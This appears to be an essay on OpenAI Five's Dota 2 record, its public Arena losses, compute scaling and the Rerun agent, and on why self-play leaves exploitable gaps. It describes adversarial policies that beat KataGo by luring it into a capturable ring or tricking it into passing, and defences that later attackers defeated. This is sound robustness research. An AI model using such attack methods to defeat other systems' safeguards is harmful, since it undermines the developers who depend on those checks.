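There is good evidence that skill mattered. The 115 winning players were fewer than 1% of the 15,019 who played competitive games. Their average rating was 6,500, according to GamesBeat, and 63% of them held the game's highest rank, Immortal. In 2018 OpenAI had put a rating of 5,500 at the 99th percentile, so the typical winner was better than at least 99% of players. GamesBeat also reports that teams with at least one win had won 24% of their games. If that figure pools all their games, they played about 175 and lost about 133. Each team would then have played six to eight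 games on average, around three times the Arena average, so the winners were persistent as well as skilled.

The most likely explanation for the ten wins is that the team found a real weakness in the agents and was good enough to exploit it for a whole game. Skill alone is not a convincing explanation, because the agents had beaten four professional teams in a row without losing a game before the Arena. The ten-win team consistently played in a way that targeted things the agents did badly. The timing also supports this explanation, since nobody won twice in a row in the first 1,900 games, when players were still comparing notes. Skill still mattered because avoiding five well-coordinated opponents while attacking several lanes takes precise timing, and a mistake can lead to a fight that the agents are likely to win.

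### What it means to be beatable

After the Arena, Brockman told GamesBeat that "no one was able to find the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits" that beat hand-programmed bots. He thought this gave OpenAI more confidence that future AI systems could be made robust. Others could conclude from the agents' 42 losses that they were exploitable. These views conflict less than they seem to, because agents without easy exploits can still be beaten in other ways.

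OpenAI Five was clearly beatable in the weakest sense, that someone could win against it once. But so is any human team, and an occasional loss in a game with this much hidden information is weak evidence about robustness.

An agent is exploitable if some strategy beats it reliably, however well it does against most opponents. The ten-win team's record nearly proves that OpenAI Five was exploitable. If the wins were consecutive, the method used above for the professional matches gives a lower bound of 69% on the team's chance of winning a game. That bound is somewhat too high, because the streak was the best among thousands of teams and the calculation ignores any games the team lost before or after it. Even so, a team with less than an even chance of winning each game would be very unlikely to win ten in a row. OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate is consistent with this, because it is an average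 over opponents who mostly did not know the strategy or could not carry it out.

The Arena gives no support to the strongest claim, that anyone could win with a simple trick. Players of ordinary skill might have beaten the 2017 bot that way, by luring creeps away from it. Brockman had asked on 20 April whether people would find exploits that let "even low-ranked teams" win, and the winners' ratings suggest that they did not. This is real progress over the earlier bot, particularly with so many people looking. However, the result comes from 78 hours of play, in which the average player spent two and a half hours with the agents. Brockman was right about what players had found, but his confidence about future systems needs more support than one weekend of play can give.

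Irpan correctly predicted that a crowd would find a strategy the agents had trouble with, but the strategy was too difficult to count as cheese. The community won long games, so gwern's test did not come out clearly in the agents' favour. N0tail's forecast looks plausible for a team that practised against these agents, although there is no record of OG trying it.

To separate the players' skill from the agents' weakness, someone could have taught the ten-win strategy to average players and counted how often they won, then had professionals play the same agents without it. The Arena closed before anyone did this. OpenAI had no plans to keep the agents available, because each new version of Dota 2 would have made them more out of date.

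## Experiments on training scale and on weaknesses left by self-play

The matches and the Arena tested finished agents but could not show why the agents had improved since August 2018, or whether other agents trained by self-play have similar weaknesses. Controlled experiments give better evidence on both questions.

### Eight times more compute

OpenAI attributed the win over OG to "8x more training compute", the one major change since the losses at The International. Most of the project's computers were already training a single agent, so the only way to add compute was to train for longer. The agents' experience grew from about 10,000 years of play to 45,000. The version that beat OG won 99.9% of games against the 2018 version, though OpenAI conceded that the newer agents had an advantage because these games used the 2019 release of Dota 2.

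Other things changed besides training time. Three days after the last game at The International, OpenAI doubled the network's memory layer, which increased the network's parameters from 44 million to 157 million. In December it gave the agents control of buyback, and in January it improved the inputs that describe areas affected by spells. Dota 2 moved from version 7.19 to 7.21, with new items and a changed map. Compute grew eightfold while experience grew only 4.5-fold, probably because the larger network needed more calculation for each step of play. OpenAI did not train the August design for eight times as long, so it is impossible to tell what longer training alone would have achieved.

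Berner and colleagues estimate that training had used 770±50 petaflop/s-days of compute by the day of the match, but they advise taking the figure "with a large grain of salt". One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, so the total is about 6.7 × 10^22 operations. This covers only the optimizers, the GPUs that adjusted the network, which made up roughly 30% of the cost. The GPUs that chose the agents' actions made up about another 30%, as did the processors that ran the games, and overheads made up the remaining 10%. The figure also leaves out small experiments, false starts and any training before the last full restart.

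### Rerun

The best test of the scaling claim is Rerun, an agent that OpenAI trained from scratch after the match, using the final game version and network design throughout. Training began on 18 May 2019, and by 12 July Rerun was winning over 98% of games against the final version of OpenAI Five. By then it had used 150±5 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a fifth of the original agent's total.

Rerun, the second training run, is good evidence for the method. With a much simpler schedule, it reached the same level as the first run, so the first result did not depend on a lucky start or ten months of improvised adjustments. OpenAI stopped Rerun while it was still improving.

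Rerun also makes it harder to accept that an eightfold increase in compute fully explains the improvement over the 2018 agent. If the agent that beat OG used eight times as much compute as the 2018 agent, the 2018 agent used roughly 100 petaflop/s-days. Rerun needed only about one and a half times that to overtake the agent that beat OG. Much of the original run's compute must have gone to things that a better design made unnecessary, such as training a smaller network and adapting to repeated changes. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the original agent levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached.

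OpenAI discovered the final design during the longer run, so Rerun's success doesn't show that the company could have saved four-fifths of the compute in 2018. Rerun also did not play the professional teams, so its 98% win rate shows only that it was better than one closely related opponent.

Even with the final design, the order of training mattered. When OpenAI included every item from the start, the agents' skill could decline because of Divine Rapier, an expensive sword that a hero drops on death and an enemy can pick up. Skill kept improving when OpenAI banned the sword. The original agents encountered it only after team spirit had reached 1, when all five heroes shared their rewards equally. Berner and colleagues suspect that introducing it earlier made rewards too variable to predict.

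### What extra compute bought

It was impractical to repeat full-scale training with one setting changed at a time, so OpenAI ran smaller experiments of about a week. It measured progress on TrueSkill, a skill scale on which random play scored 0, a scripted bot about 105 and the agent that beat OG 254.

One experiment varied the batch size, the amount of play that the optimizers use for each adjustment. Training with Rerun's batch of 983,040 time steps, eight times the baseline of 122,880, reached a score of 175 about 2.5 times as fast. The larger batch needed about eight times as many machines, so reaching the same skill took around 3.2 times as much compute. OpenAI estimated that Rerun would have taken five months instead of two with the smaller batch. The speedup was greater at higher skill, so the larger batch may be more worthwhile later in training, but the experiment stopped well short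 of professional level.

Training also depended on fresh data. Using each piece of play two or three times, instead of about once, roughly halved the speed of learning. When OpenAI cut the number of machines playing games to an eighth, the optimizers used each piece about six times on average, and the agent seemed to settle at a score below 75, worse than the scripted bot. Having fewer and less varied games may have caused some of this decline. Training also slowed considerably when the data was a few minutes old, by which time the network had advanced about eight versions. Extra compute therefore helped only because OpenAI had also built a system that supplied enough fresh games.

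OpenAI also tested how far ahead the agent could learn to plan. The time horizon is H = T/(1 − γ), where T is the 0.133 seconds between decisions and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. OpenAI took a trained agent with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with longer ones. Horizons of 6 to 12 minutes gave higher win rates against the starting agent, with diminishing returns. The gains are notable because OpenAI had expected long games to require a different kind of algorithm. But Rerun's horizon never exceeded 6 minutes, so the original agent's final horizon of 14 minutes was not necessary to reach that agent's level.

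### Other games and language models

Berner and colleagues hypothesised that their methods could solve any continuous, zero-sum, two-team game that computers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. Tencent's success in Honor of Kings supports only a weaker version of this hypothesis, because the game closely resembles Dota 2 and Tencent also needed teacher networks to handle 40 heroes.

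StarCraft II is a harder case for the hypothesis. It is zero-sum and easy to simulate, yet DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that playing against a mixture of past versions did not produce strong enough agents. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes another StarCraft II agent that consistently overtook its past versions, including when it learned with PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, but this was not enough to discover robust or new strategies. Neither project copied OpenAI's full method, with its shaped rewards, heavy randomisation and very large batches, so the hypothesis could still be true of StarCraft II. OpenAI Five solved its restricted version of Dota 2 if "solve" means beating professionals, but the Arena showed that it did not if the word means leaving opponents no reliable way to win.

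Reinforcement learning has since become central to training large language models, and researchers have studied scale more systematically there. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) draws on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. As compute increased, performance followed an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling. Many details of the training recipe mainly affected how efficiently a run approached its ceiling, but some recipes had higher ceilings, and larger models did better. For stable recipes, researchers could predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. This fits the comparison between OpenAI Five and Rerun, where design mattered as well as compute. However, these curves measure typical rather than worst-case performance.

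### Why self-play can leave gaps

Self-play works best when skill is transitive, meaning that an agent that beats its predecessor also beats everyone the predecessor could beat. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that skill is not transitive in games with cycles, such as rock-paper-scissors. If the first version of an agent always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third learns scissors, and the fourth goes back to rock. Each version always beats the one before it, but the fourth is the same as the first.

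To avoid this problem, OpenAI Five played a fifth of its games against past versions of itself. In theory, an agent that repeatedly finds the best reply to an even mixture of all its past policies will approach an equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, that means choosing each move a third of the time.

The theory assumes that the agent can find the best reply. Suppose instead that, in rock-paper-scissors, training has only produced versions that always play rock or always play paper. An agent that always plays paper beats every rock version and draws with every paper version, so training doesn't push it to change, but it loses every game to an opponent that plays scissors. If a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, this agent's exploitability, the most that an ideal opponent can gain per game, is 1. An agent that plays each move a third of the time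 has an exploitability of 0, but it only breaks even against the rock versions. A good record against past versions therefore doesn't show that an agent is hard to exploit.

In a complex game, an agent training by self-play can easily miss an effective counter-strategy. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries air units, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so it is likely to abandon them before learning to use them well. Split-pushing in Dota 2 may have been hard to learn for the same reason, because it takes many well-timed decisions before it gives an advantage.

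### Agents trained to find weaknesses

DeepMind's solution was to train opponents to expose the main agents' flaws. AlphaStar's "league" had three main agents, one for each of StarCraft II's playable races, and nine exploiters. Three of the exploiters, called main exploiters, trained to beat the main agents. Once a main exploiter had beaten all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or had run out of time, DeepMind saved a copy and reset the exploiter to a network that imitated human players, so it had to look for a weakness again. The other six exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

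The main agents spent 35% of their games on ordinary self-play and 50% on past members of the league, with more games against those hardest to beat. The other 15% went mainly to past main exploiters and to old opponents they could no longer beat. Over 44 days, the league produced almost 900 different players.

In smaller experiments, Vinyals and colleagues found that agents trained by simple self-play reached a high skill rating but forgot more of what they had learned. During the full run, the main agents improved against separate test agents that followed particular human strategies. This suggests that the league made them more robust, though human data also contributed, as a starting point and a source of varied strategies.

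AlphaStar never had an equivalent of the Arena. It played online under anonymous accounts and finished above 99.8% of ranked players, but Vinyals and colleagues state that these conditions did not directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play. They stopped one set of games early because players had identified the agent, so it is unclear whether a determined group could have found a weakness in AlphaStar as the ten-win team did in OpenAI Five.

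### The attack on KataGo

The clearest evidence on self-play comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture groups of enemy stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play and, unlike OpenAI Five, searches through possible continuations before it moves. Researchers measure this search in "visits" per move, and at 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best humans.

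The attackers trained an adversarial policy, an agent that learns to beat one fixed opponent. It started from random parameters and played against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attackers could run that network on any position but did not use its internal parameters. The adversary would have learned little from losing every game to a superhuman program, so the attackers started it against early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones, with more search, as it improved.

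Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. After the attackers prevented KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its next games.

The researchers trained another adversary against the patched KataGo, using 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it found a much more serious weakness: it could lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original at 4,096 visits. Even at 10 million visits, which would take over an hour a move on a high-end home computer, it won 72% of 50 games. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above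 99% until shortly before it lost the ring. OpenAI Five's estimate of 95% in the first game against OG therefore deserves some caution, since an agent's estimate can be very high and still be wrong.

The adversary was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it, yet it beat KataGo, which beats professionals. This cycle included a program far stronger than the best humans, although some researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer as players get stronger. The adversary's strategy was also simple enough for people to learn. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Other players used the strategy to beat several other Go programs.

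### Attempts to fix KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained such rings. The original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the improved program at 4,096 visits using a variation of the same trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One was a repeated contest in which they trained an adversary, trained KataGo to beat it, and went through this cycle nine times. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Each defence lost to newly trained attackers:

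| Defence | New attack | Visits by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | Trick involving a gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 version) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the contest | 65,536 | 42% |
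| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when that program searched 65,536 positions. KataGo could also learn to beat any single fixed attack with little compute, but what it learned did not carry over well to new variations, even when a human would hardly notice the difference. In the nine-round contest, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

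The transformer result rules out one popular explanation, that convolutional networks cannot follow a large ring around the board. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since a program that plays only against itself may never face an opponent that exploits its mistakes. They have not shown this directly, which would require training an equally strong Go program in a different way, perhaps with a league, and then attacking it just as hard. They call league-like methods promising but did not test one.

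More recent work has looked for less resource-intensive ways to find weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for game situations in which an agent makes mistakes, without first training an adversary. It could help with the most resource-intensive part of the nine-round contest, although researchers would still have to fix the weaknesses in a way that generalises.

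### How far this applies to OpenAI Five

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues report an adversarial policy trained against OpenAI Five. Rerun won 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, but it is not an adversarial policy because it learned by playing itself. Wang and colleagues distinguish an attack, which targets a specific weakness, from training a stronger player.

The Go experiments show that a high win rate reveals little about the worst case. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their attack. The Arena gave players only 78 hours to look for weaknesses in OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five also acted directly on its network's output without searching ahead, and KataGo was easiest to beat when it played that way.

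The win rates from the Go experiments do not transfer to OpenAI Five. Dota 2 has hidden information and five heroes a side, and OpenAI Five trained with much more randomisation, which may have removed some weaknesses of this kind. The Go adversary was also a poor player with one very effective trick, while the people who beat OpenAI Five were mostly among the best Dota 2 players in the world.

Training an adversary against a frozen copy of OpenAI Five could have tested whether a weak player with the right trick could beat it. The ring attack on KataGo used 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training. The same share of OpenAI Five's training compute would have been about 108 petaflop/s-days, less than OpenAI used for Rerun.
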